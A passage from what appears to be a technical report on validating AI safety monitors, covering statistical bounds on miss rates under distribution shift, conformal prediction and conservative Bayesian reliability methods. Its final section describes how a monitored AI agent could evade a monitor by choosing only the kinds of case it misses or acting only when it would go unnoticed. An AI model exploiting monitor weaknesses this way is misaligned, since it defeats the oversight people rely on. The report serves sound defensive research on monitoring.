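If *d* is at most 0.1, the bound is 11%. This bound covers both untested kinds of case and changes in the mix, but it has to allow for the whole 10% falling on cases that the monitor misses. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives the standard theorem for overall error, which counts both misses and false alarms. That theorem has a further term for how often the right label has changed.

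The claim that the distance is only 0.1 is much stronger than it sounds. In an equal mix of constructed and real dangerous transcripts at distance *d*, the best possible classifier could tell the two apart with accuracy ½ + *d*/2, which is only 55% for a distance of 0.1. If a trained classifier reaches 75%, the distance must be at least 0.5. But a classifier's failure to beat guessing is little evidence that the distance is small, since a better classifier might succeed. Fomin's classifier correctly named a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, which suggests that attacks from different sources are usually much further apart than 0.1.

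A developer could compare the monitor's scores on constructed and real attacks instead of the transcripts, because the distance between the scores can be smaller. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out that applying the same function to two datasets never increases the total variation distance between them, and often reduces it a lot. But this comparison needs a fair sample of real attacks, including ones the monitor missed, and a developer with such a sample could estimate the miss rate directly.

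None of these three assumptions can replace another. The total variation distance can be as high as 0.8 when the density ratio is at most 5, and the density ratio can be infinite even when the distance is only 0.1.

### Reweighting a test to match a known mix

A developer may know more about the difference than a single number. Suppose 30 of the 300 transcripts are long and 270 are short, but long ones make up half of the dangerous cases in deployment. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each transcript a weight *w* equal to its density ratio (deployment share divided by test share). A long transcript gets 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a short one gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The estimated deployment miss rate is the total weight of the missed transcripts divided by the total weight of all 300.

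The correction can be large even when no kind of input is rare. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines an image classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Either tester could reweight the results to match Germany's actual ratio of cats to dogs and get 90.7%.

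Weighting has a cost in precision, because a few heavily weighted cases now decide most of the result. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

In the example, the weights add up to 300 and their squares add up to about 833, so the effective sample size is 300²/833 ≈ 108. The 300 transcripts are about as informative as 108 drawn from the deployment mix.

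Putting the effective sample size of 108 into the formula for a test with no misses gives a bound of 2.7%, which is too low. A monitor that catches every short attack and misses 9.5% of long ones would have a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, but its miss rate in deployment would be 4.75%. The effective sample size is only a heuristic for the precision of a weighted average, and it is least reliable when all the misses could be in the heavily weighted group.

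Bounding the error rate separately for each group is safer. With no errors observed, 30 long transcripts give an upper bound of 9.5%, and 270 short ones give 1.1%. For an even mix of long and short transcripts, the combined bound is 5.3%. Each group's bound has a 5% chance of failing, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. Raising the joint confidence to 95% requires 97.5% confidence for each group, which increases the combined bound to 6.5%.

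### A tighter bound from nuclear software

Nuclear engineers have a better method for the same problem. Testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. Such a claim assumes that the mix of simulated demands matches the operational profile, which is how often each kind of demand occurs in use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), gives a bound on the failure probability when the mix doesn't match.

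Let kind *i* have *nᵢ* tests, an unknown miss rate *qᵢ* and a share *pᵢ* of the dangerous cases in deployment. The probability of a completely clean test is the product of all the (1 − *qᵢ*)^*nᵢ*, and this is never more than exp(−Σ*nᵢqᵢ*). At 95% confidence, the assessor considers only miss rates that would give a clean test at least 5% of the time, so Σ*nᵢqᵢ* is at most ln 20, or about 3. The deployment miss rate is Σ*pᵢqᵢ*. Writing each term as (*pᵢ*/*nᵢ*) × *nᵢqᵢ* shows that the sum cannot exceed the largest *pᵢ*/*nᵢ* times 3:

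deployment miss rate ≤ 3 × max(*pᵢ*/*nᵢ*).

For the long transcripts *pᵢ*/*nᵢ* is 0.5/30, and for the short ones 0.5/270. The bound is therefore 3 × 0.5/30 = 5.0% at a full 95% confidence, or 4.75% without the exponential approximation. This is tighter than combining the separate bounds, because combining them allows for a monitor that is as bad as each test permits on both lengths at once. Such a monitor would pass the whole test only 0.25% of the time.

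Bishop and Povyakalo also express the result as a number of relevant tests. The mix has changed by at most a factor of 5, so 300/5 = 60 of the tests are relevant: all 30 long transcripts and 30 of the short ones. The other 240 short transcripts do not tighten the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo also criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which multiplies ln 20 by Σ*pᵢ*²/*nᵢ* instead of by the maximum. That sum is one divided by the effective sample size, so the criticism also applies to the 2.7% above. In their example, Ehrenberger's formula gives less than a sixth of the true bound.

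That example has 3,000 failure-free tests over five kinds of demand, with only six tests of the rarest kind. If this mix matches the real demands, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of that kind, a 10% increase in testing, lowers it to 0.22%. Teams testing a monitor should likewise add tests for the kinds of attack whose frequency is least certain, even if they expect those attacks to be rare.

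The method assumes a test with no failures. When nuclear testers see a failure, they correct the software and restart the test, which is rarely practical for a monitor that misses 10% of attacks. The developer of such a monitor needs importance weighting or a separate interval for each kind of attack.

### When only the tested kinds are known

The mix of transcripts in deployment is often unknown. In that case, the worst-subgroup bound allows for deployment consisting entirely of the least-tested kind. The earlier 9.5%, for ten kinds with 30 clean transcripts each, is such a bound.

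Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives bounds between that figure and 1%. If the developer can defend a cap on the share of any one kind, the cap replaces *pᵢ*. With 30 tests per kind, a cap of 30% gives a bound of 3 × 0.3/30 = 3%, and a cap of 20% gives 2%. Without a cap, the developer would need about 300 clean transcripts of every kind, or 3,000 in all, to claim a bound of 1%.

Broad kinds are easy to fill with tests but may contain a sub-kind that the monitor always misses, while narrow kinds have few tests each, which raises the bound. A developer who draws the boundaries after seeing the results can also hide a weak spot by merging it with an easier kind, so the safety case should fix the kinds in advance.

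Other fields have ways to find out the mix. Wiesbrock's report on automatic trains builds a probability model of operating conditions, such as the weather and objects near the track, and draws representative tests from it. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) pool driving data from a fleet to update the operational profile, then add tests where the new profile raises the risk.

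A monitor's developer can count kinds of traffic in the same way, but the bounds depend on the mix of kinds among dangerous cases. Long transcripts, for example, could make up 5% of traffic but half of all sabotage. A driving log records the street whether or not the car fails there, but an agent's log doesn't label sabotage that nobody noticed. A generous cap is therefore usually easier to defend than an estimate of the mix.

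### Conformal prediction when the inputs change

The bounds so far limit how high the miss rate could be at a fixed threshold. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold to meet a target miss rate. To hold the miss rate to 1%, the developer could sort the monitor's scores on the 300 dangerous transcripts and set the threshold at the third lowest. A new dangerous transcript from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the ranking, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is 3/301, just under 1%.

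This guarantee is weaker than a 95% upper bound. The 1% is an average over all the sets of 300 transcripts the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from a particular set can do worse.

The guarantee also depends on the new case coming from the same population as the old ones. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections to test prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on average without a shift and 82.2% when they changed the mix of inputs, so the error rate rose from about 10% to about 18%.

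Their remedy is to weight each calibration case by its density ratio before choosing the cutoff. Average coverage returned to 90.8% with the true ratios and was 91.0% with ratios estimated from the data. Coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift. With the true ratios, the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

Thirty long transcripts are too few for the weighted method to set a useful threshold for long transcripts. The method has to allow for the possibility that a new transcript scores lower than all the old ones, and it gives this possibility the new transcript's share of the total weight. For a long transcript, that share is 5/305, or 1.6%. This exceeds the 1% target, so the method can keep its guarantee only by flagging every long transcript. For a short transcript, the share is 0.2%, so the method can set an ordinary threshold.

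Weighting cannot correct for kinds of input that were never tested. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the standard condition that anything possible in deployment must also be possible in the calibration data. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends weighting to prevalence shift, but the weights must still come from a known ratio.

Barber and colleagues drop that requirement. The developer fixes a weight for each case in advance, usually higher for recent cases, and accepts a limited loss of coverage. For independent data with equal weights, the loss is at most about twice the average total variation distance between the old cases and the new one. If each distance *d* is 0.1, the more exact bound 2*d* − *d*² is 19 percentage points, so a target miss rate of 1% could become 20%. The direct bound of 11% is better here, because all 300 transcripts come from one distribution.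 The general result is meant for cases whose distributions differ from one another, as when traffic drifts. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends it from coverage to other kinds of error.

The weighted method did well on gradual drift. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes against a target of 90%, and the version that gave recent data more weight covered 89.0%. The ordinary method did worse when the difference was sharper. Calibrated on American counties in the Eastern time zone and used to predict the change in the 2020 presidential vote elsewhere, it covered only 74.3% of outcomes.

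Giving recent data more weight also makes the sample as a whole count for less. In the electricity experiment, each case counted 1% less than the one after it. Weighted this way, the developer's 300 transcripts would have a total weight of about 94, and the lowest target the method could meet without flagging everything would be just over 1%. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive loss can be large compared with a very low error target, and that no method can guarantee coverage for a completely unfamiliar distribution without further assumptions.

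### What small samples cannot certify

Even with no shift, the lowest target that a useful conformal threshold can guarantee with *n* dangerous cases is 1/(*n* + 1). Guaranteeing a lower target requires blocking everything.

Ray (2026) encountered this floor in *What Can Be Enforced?*, which tested 23 AI judges that rate how risky an agent's task is. The data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and included only 35 violations. Ray repeatedly split these in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to check it. Seventeen or 18 violations are too few to support a target miss rate of 5%, since even 1/19 is 5.3%. At that target, the procedure set every judge's threshold to block everything, which reduced the miss rate to zero but made the monitors useless.

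Higher targets could be met, but often only by blocking many harmless tasks. At a target of 10%, the judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless tasks. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%. Of all 92 combinations of judge and target, 24 blocked everything and 26 had an upper bound within the target. In the other 42, the measured miss rate met the target but the upper bound did not, and Ray declines to call such results certificates.

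With the 300 transcripts, the lowest miss rate that can be certified is 1/301, or 0.33%. That can be too high when an agent has many chances to do harm. Ray's procedure divides the target for a whole episode by the number of steps, so holding the risk to 5% over 20 steps requires a miss rate of 0.25% per step, which 300 examples are too few to certify. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division, but the developer then needs a few hundred dangerous episodes instead of a few hundred dangerous actions.

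### Unlabelled traffic does not reveal the miss rate

Developers have far more unlabelled traffic than labelled attacks, and some of the methods above use that traffic. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated their density ratios by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of being new, then *p*/(1 − *p*) is proportional to that input's density ratio.

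For a monitor, this gives the ratio for all traffic. It matches the ratio for dangerous cases only if the dangerous share of every kind of case has changed by the same factor. A hand-built test set gives little reason to believe this, since the dangerous share of each kind depends on what the team decided to write.

The difficulty extends beyond any one technique. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), proves that completely knowing the labelled validation distribution and the unlabelled deployment distribution is not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy in deployment. Doing so also requires an assumption that fixes how likely each label is for each input.

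Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous transcripts and 10% of the harmless ones in a validation set with equal numbers of each. In deployment, it flags 400 of 1,600 unlabelled transcripts.

| | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | 270 | 30 | 130 | 1,170 | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 360 | 120 | 40 | 1,080 | 25% |

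Under prevalence shift, the monitor still flags 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones, so 400 flags and 1,200 passes imply 300 dangerous cases. Under covariate shift, nine in ten flagged transcripts are still dangerous, and so is one in ten of those that passed. Both assumptions fit the same counts, so the assessor cannot tell from the traffic which is right. If the assessor assumes neither, the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that no single method can work for both kinds of shift.

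In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues studied what a learner must assume about how two distributions are related when it has labels from only one. Garg and colleagues extended the problem from training a good classifier to merely estimating how good an existing one is.

Garg and colleagues also offer a method that often works in practice. It finds the confidence level below which the share of validation cases equals the classifier's error rate, then uses the share of deployment cases below that level as the estimated error rate in deployment. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, it would be of little use for a rare danger, because it estimates overall accuracy. If one transcript in 100,000 is dangerous, a monitor that misses every dangerous transcript loses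 only 0.001 percentage points of overall accuracy.

### Which bounds are worth stating

The table applies the bounds to clean tests of two sizes. The last column is the limit as the number of tests grows.

| What the developer can defend about dangerous cases in deployment | 300 tests | 3,000 tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same population as the tests | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 5% belong to untested kinds, the rest match the tests | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5% |
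| No kind is more than 5 times as common | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Half are long, against a tenth of the tests | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| All belong to ten equally tested kinds, in an unknown mix | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Total variation distance is at most 0.1 | 11.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

The bounds that depend on the mix of known kinds are the most useful, because a developer can lower them by running more tests. Bounds that depend on the unseen share or the total variation distance have a floor that more testing on the old population cannot lower. For example, a total variation distance of 0.1 keeps the bound on the miss rate at 10% or above, which is too high for a safety case that needs 1%.

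A weaker claim might still hold. The total variation bound supports a recall of only 89%, but with the 95% coverage and 80% follow-up assumed earlier, the monitor would still lead to about 68% of dangerous actions being stopped. That may be enough if it is one of several safeguards.

The total variation bound is the most likely to become vacuous in practice. Two collections of long transcripts will usually differ in some way that a classifier can detect, whether or not the difference affects the monitor, and when the total variation distance is near 1, the bound is near 100%. After 300 tests with no errors, the density-ratio bound exceeds 100% only once some kind of transcript is about 100 times as common as in the validation set.

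In the earlier example, an attack grew from 0.1% of the test population to 60% of dangerous cases, a ratio of 600. The bound is then useless, as it should be for a monitor that misses 60% of dangerous cases. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 180,000 tests drawn at random from the old population, all without a miss. A team that knew the new mix would need only 300 tests without a miss, 180 of them on the new attack. These methods are therefore mainly useful for directing tests towards kinds of attack that somebody has already thought of. For other kinds, the developer has to defend a value of *u*.

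## Bounds when the assessor doubts that test results carry over

Often nobody can defend a value for *u*, or for any other measure of how far deployment differs from the test. The assessor may still be, for example, 90% sure that the monitor's miss rate on real attacks is no higher than the 1% bound from the 300 constructed attacks. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out what such a belief implies. One of their main examples was a nuclear reactor's protection software, where a failure to respond corresponds to a monitor's miss.

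### What a 10% doubt costs

Let *y* be the claimed bound on the miss rate and *x* the assessor's probability that the bound is wrong. The probability that the monitor misses the next dangerous case is an average over all the miss rates it might have, weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in each. The assessor has said only that a share 1 − *x* of this belief belongs to miss rates of *y* or less. The average is highest when all of that share sits exactly at *y* and the remaining *x* sits at a miss rate of 100%:

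P(miss) ≤ (1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With *y* = 1% and *x* = 10%, the bound is 10.9%. A clean test on 3,000 transcripts of the same kind would lower *y* to 0.1% and the bound to 10.1%, but no number of such tests could bring the bound below 10%. Bishop and colleagues point out that an expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the failure rate is below 0.01% to claim a 0.1% chance of failure.

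Strictly, *x* must also include sampling error, but the examples below leave it out to keep the arithmetic simple. If the test is relevant, an assessor who initially considered every miss rate equally likely would be about 95% sure of the 1% bound after the clean test. Adding a 10% doubt about relevance gives *x* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%, and the bound becomes 15.4%.

### One doubt shared by ten attempts

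The formula has the same form as the earlier bound, but with *x*, a degree of belief, in place of *u*, the share of cases that are of untested kinds. The difference matters when there is more than one attempt.

Suppose a safety case includes the argument that a misaligned agent would have to act many times to do serious harm, so even a mediocre monitor would eventually catch it. If the monitor has 50% recall and the agent makes ten independent attempts, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. But suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the monitor never detects this behaviour and a 50% chance that it always does. The probability of catching any single attempt is still 50%, but the probability of catching at least one of the ten falls to 50%, because a monitor that misses one attempt misses them all.

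Bishop and colleagues warn against treating their bound as an ordinary failure rate and raising it to a power. For the monitor with *y* = 1% and *x* = 10%, this mistake can make the result too high or too low:

| Claim about ten attempts | Treating 10.9% as the miss rate | Keeping the doubt shared |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches all ten | 32% | 81% |
| The monitor catches at least one | over 99.99% | 90% |

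The top row matters if a single missed action could cause the catastrophe, in which case the shortcut overstates the risk. If the company would shut the agent down after one confirmed flag, the bottom row matters instead, and the shortcut puts a one-in-ten risk of complete failure at almost zero.

Adding monitors has the same problem. If a developer validated two monitors on the same transcripts, a doubt about those transcripts applies to both, so multiplying their miss rates would be wrong.

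### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

The bound above uses only the assessor's initial beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference updates such beliefs on new evidence, using only those the assessor can defend. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every range of miss rates, but experts find it hard to give even one or two of these probabilities.

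1. The assessor states partial beliefs, such as "90% sure that the miss rate is at most 1%", and the evidence for them.
2. The method then considers every prior that fits. One such prior puts the 90% at a miss rate of 0.2%, and another spreads it evenly between 0% and 1%. The assessor doesn't have to choose.
3. New evidence arrives. If the monitor catches *n* dangerous cases out of *n*, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight that each prior gives to a miss rate *m* by (1 − *m*)^*n* and rescales the total to 100%. Every prior now has a posterior, its updated version.
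4. The assessor reports the worst answer that any of these posteriors gives to the question at hand. The prior behind it is the worst-case prior.

Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst-case prior for the chance of failing on the next case has two points. It puts 90% of the belief at *y* and 10% at some higher miss rate *z*. Once the monitor has caught anything, *z* can't be 100%. A *z* only slightly above *y* would barely raise the chance of failure, while a very high *z* would make the clean record so unlikely that it would keep almost no weight after applying Bayes' rule. The worst *z* is between these extremes and falls as the record grows. For the monitor with *y* = 1%, it is about 10% after ten catches and 3% after fifty.

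The next table gives the resulting bounds for this monitor and for an example from Bishop and colleagues in which the expert is 90% sure that the failure rate is below 0.05%.

| Representative cases, all handled correctly | Monitor, *y* = 1% | Software, *y* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 0.76% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.42% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.13% |

A handful of relevant cases supports a bound that thousands of cases of doubtful relevance could not. The cases must be a fair sample of those the monitor handles in use, and whoever checks the results must recognise every failure. Fifty more constructed transcripts would not qualify, because the doubt is about whether results on constructed transcripts carry over. Fifty real attacks found only because the monitor flagged them would not qualify either, because they leave out any attacks it missed.

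The values in each column cannot fall below that column's *y*, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to lower rates. An expert who wants to claim a value below *y* needs to add a belief, such as some probability that the software has no faults.

### When a perfect record is suspicious

The update in step 3 assumes that the test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is not quite sure of this. In its model, positive correlation means that successes and failures tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, a system that passes one test passes them all. Salako and Zhao suggest this could happen because the tests are unrepresentatively easy or because the checker fails to notice errors. A test of a monitor on constructed attacks could easily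 have both problems.

The assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. As clean tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, and negative correlation makes no noticeable difference to this.

A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, by Salako and Zhao (2022), extends the result to assessors with only partial beliefs about the failure rate. The same reasoning applies to a monitor. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a monitor misses at most 0.1% of attacks, and gives a 5% probability that its test results are positively correlated. The developer wants to claim a miss rate of at most 1%. Worst-case confidence in that claim starts at 75% and reaches 90% after 300 tests without a miss, but falls to 43% by 3,000. It falls because the longer record makes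 it more likely that the tests are correlated and the miss rate is above 1%. A monitor that misses 0.1% of attacks would get through 3,000 independent tests without a miss only 5% of the time, while one with a miss rate just above 1% would do so 99% of the time if all the tests give the same result.

This collapse depends on the worst-case prior, which puts the whole 75% at 0.1%. It would not happen if the assessor gave some probability to the system being perfect. For example, if the assessor is 70% sure that a reactor's protection system has no faults, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93% with the same 5% doubt. That belief is plausible for very simple software, but Salako and Zhao rule it out for self-driving cars because the cars rely on imperfect machine learning, which AI monitors also rely on.

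A few scattered misses can help the assessor gain confidence in the monitor. Tests that all pass or all fail together would not produce scattered misses, so the misses are evidence against that kind of dependence. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then grow towards certainty as further successes accumulate. A developer whose monitor never misses could run a deliberately weakened version through the same test. If the weakened version also passes, the test is too easy. If it fails, the test can at least detect a weak monitor, though the attacks may still be unlike the real ones.

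### What coarse failure data can hide

Leaving out detail can also stop the method from being conservative. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, applied it to a self-driving car's runtime safety monitor, which allows or blocks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes. The claim was about the sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss. Some assessors had detailed logs that gave the type of each error, and others had coarse logs that gave only the number of errors.

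The assessors began 90% confident that the monitor met a target of about one error in ten billion decisions, and needed 95% confidence in a looser bound. Coarse and detailed logs led to the same answer until the monitor made an error. In one case, the first error came after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor with detailed logs then needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions, a thousand times as many as an assessor with coarse logs.

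That comparison assumes there is evidence that even a good monitor makes both types of error at some tiny rate. Without such evidence, an assessor with detailed logs could never regain the lost confidence.

Suppose the error was a miss. An assessor who knows this must consider that good monitors may only make false alarms. If so, the miss came from a bad monitor, and no number of later successes can change that. An assessor who knows only that one error occurred can attribute it to a false alarm by a good monitor. This assessor is more confident because they know less, which a conservative method should not allow.

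When test records don't show which errors were misses and which were false alarms, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor work out the worst-case confidence for every possible split and report the lowest. With two unlabelled errors, the possible splits are two misses, one miss and one false alarm, or two false alarms. A developer can avoid the problem by logging the type of each error.

The repair is needed because the method guarantees a worst-case answer only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) call this conservatism relative, not absolute. Their 2026 results also hold only between significant software updates or changes of environment, so the assessor needs a further belief to carry evidence across such a change.

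### Evidence from an earlier system or environment

The usual further belief is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an old system whose failure rate *p* is known exactly, and an assessor who has confidence *c* that its replacement is no worse. The expected failure rate of the replacement is then at most 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* = *y* and *c* = 1 − *x*, this is again *x* + *y* − *xy*. An assessor who is certain that the replacement is no worse (*c* = 1) can still claim only the old rate, *p*.

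Littlewood and colleagues warn that using the assessor's beliefs about an old system as the prior for a new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly better. Suppose an old monitor has a miss rate of either 1% or 50%, with equal probability. An update would cut a 50% miss rate to 5% but leave a 1% miss rate unchanged. The old and updated monitors each catch 20 relevant attacks out of 20. That record all but rules out 50%, so the old monitor's expected miss rate is 1.0%. Twenty attacks are too few to rule out 5%, so the updated monitor's expected miss rate is 2.2%. An assessor who reused the old prior would put it at 1.0%.

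The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its environment changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated in autumn and winter and now has to operate in spring and summer. They justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter by noting that adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. For each season, the assessor is also 80% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The claim to be supported is that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000.

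After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, worst-case confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios add little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much they can raise confidence. Up to that limit, each old winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new summer one. This fraction depends on the assumed numbers and may not hold for AI monitors.

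A developer using this argument has to show that deployment is no harder for the monitor than the test. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe how a stress test can support this claim. Testers include difficult kinds of case more often than they occur in real use, but keep the cases within each kind typical. The failure rate in the test should then be at least as high as in use. The claim can still be wrong if the testers misjudge which kinds are difficult or a fault in the test generator makes the cases untypical. Constructed attacks often fall short of this standard. For example, the prompt-injection detector described earlier did better on synthetic records than on original malicious ones.

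The usual alternative is to reject old evidence outright. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508, for instance, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues object that small changes rarely ruin reliability, so the old record still has some value as evidence.

### Is the doubt invented, and is the worst case too harsh?

All of these results depend on somebody supplying a number such as *x*, and a sceptic can fairly ask where it comes from. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that the available methods for predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which a team finds defects, "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". An assessor who turns an impression of a careful team into "90% sure" is open to the same criticism. Bishop and colleagues accept part of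 this criticism, noting that experts are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities.

One reply is that someone still has to decide whether to deploy the system. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* argues, about risks from AI in general, that assessors often have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and have no alternative when a choice is unavoidable. Leaving *x* out of a safety case in effect sets it to zero, which is also a made-up number and much less plausible.

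Track records can narrow the range. Salako and colleagues suggest basing the doubt on how often similar claims have failed in the past. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg do something similar for scientific arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. A developer could count how often a monitor's miss rate on a held-out kind of attack exceeded the bound calculated from the other kinds. The count would be crude and would provide little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has collected, but it would probably rule out an *x* of 1% for many monitors.

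The other complaint is that assuming a 100% miss rate is far too pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues themselves describe the bound based on prior beliefs alone as too conservative for practical use. Ord and colleagues use the same kind of formula without assuming that a flawed argument makes catastrophe certain. In their example, a report's argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, which is still about a thousand times the reported figure.

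For the monitor, this means replacing the 100% with a miss rate *w* that the assessor thinks is the highest plausible one if the test proves irrelevant. The bound becomes (1 − *x*)*y* + *xw*. With *y* = 1%:

| Doubt *x* | *w* = 100% | *w* = 50% | *w* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 1.19% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 3.45% | 1.95% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 10.8% | 4.8% |

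How much the dispute over *x* matters depends on the miss rate the safety case requires. If the rate must be below 25%, every entry in the table passes and the dispute does not need to be settled. If it must be below 2%, the assessor has to defend both numbers.

An assessor needs separate evidence to justify a low *w*. A monitor that misses every attack is less far-fetched than it sounds, since Kramár and colleagues' linear probe missed almost every long attack. Salako and Muhammad (2025) argue that when the worst case looks ridiculous, the assessor's stated beliefs are at fault for not excluding it, and the assessor should find evidence that rules it out. As the assessor adds justified beliefs, the answer moves towards that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

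Until then, the conservative method requires far more testing. In one of their examples, an ordinary uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands to support a claim about the next 46, while the conservative method requires 46,861. A developer with a few hundred dangerous transcripts doesn't have enough data for this, and would do better to work on reducing *x*.

Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If either argument alone would support the 1% bound and each has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the bound on the probability of a miss falls from 10.9% to about 2%. This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent. Arguments based on two test sets by the same team, with the same idea of what sabotage looks like, would probably both be flawed if one was.

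## When the monitored party can adapt to the monitor

A person or AI model trying to get past a monitor can choose which cases to send it. The methods so far don't account for this, because they treat the dangerous cases in deployment as draws from some population, even if an unfamiliar one.

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangerous cases, all of one recognisable kind, and flags everything else. A party that doesn't know this, and whose cases have the same mix as the test, gets past the monitor 1% of the time. A party that does know it sends only that kind and gets past every time. The test measured the 1% correctly, but the figure describes only the first party. Lowering it to 0.01% would not help against the second, as long as the weak kind still exists and the party can recognise it. (The earlier bounds give no help either. The weak kind has become 100 times as common, and the total variation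 distance is 0.99.)

Now suppose the misses are random, so that the monitor has a 1% chance of missing any dangerous case of any kind. Knowing about the monitor then doesn't help the monitored party choose cases that will be missed. Both monitors would get the same score in a test, so an assessor needs to know what the missed cases have in common as well as how many there were. If the monitor's output varies from run to run, the developer can rerun it on each missed case. A case it misses every time suggests a fixed weakness.

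The monitored party can also choose when to act. Suppose an AI agent has 10,000 opportunities a week to do harm, and the monitor would miss the harm in 100 of them. If the agent does harm only in those 100 cases, the monitor catches none of it.

### Average-case, worst-case and limited-knowledge claims

A safety case can make three different claims about a miss rate.

- An average-case claim gives the miss rate over a stated population of cases. In the example it is 1%.
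- A worst-case claim gives the miss rate on the kind of case that the monitor handles worst, out of all the kinds that could occur. In the example it is 100%.
- A limited-knowledge claim gives the highest miss rate that a party with stated knowledge, skill and number of attempts could achieve. If there is a 10% chance that the party knows about the weak kind, the miss rate on a single attempt is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9%.

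The 10.9% is the same as the earlier result for a 10% doubt about a test's relevance, because both calculations take a weighted average of a 1% miss rate and a 100% miss rate.

The test on 300 transcripts supports an average-case claim. The 9.5% bound for ten kinds of attack is closer to a worst-case claim because it holds for any mix of those kinds, including one that an opponent picks. It does not hold if the opponent finds a new kind of attack.

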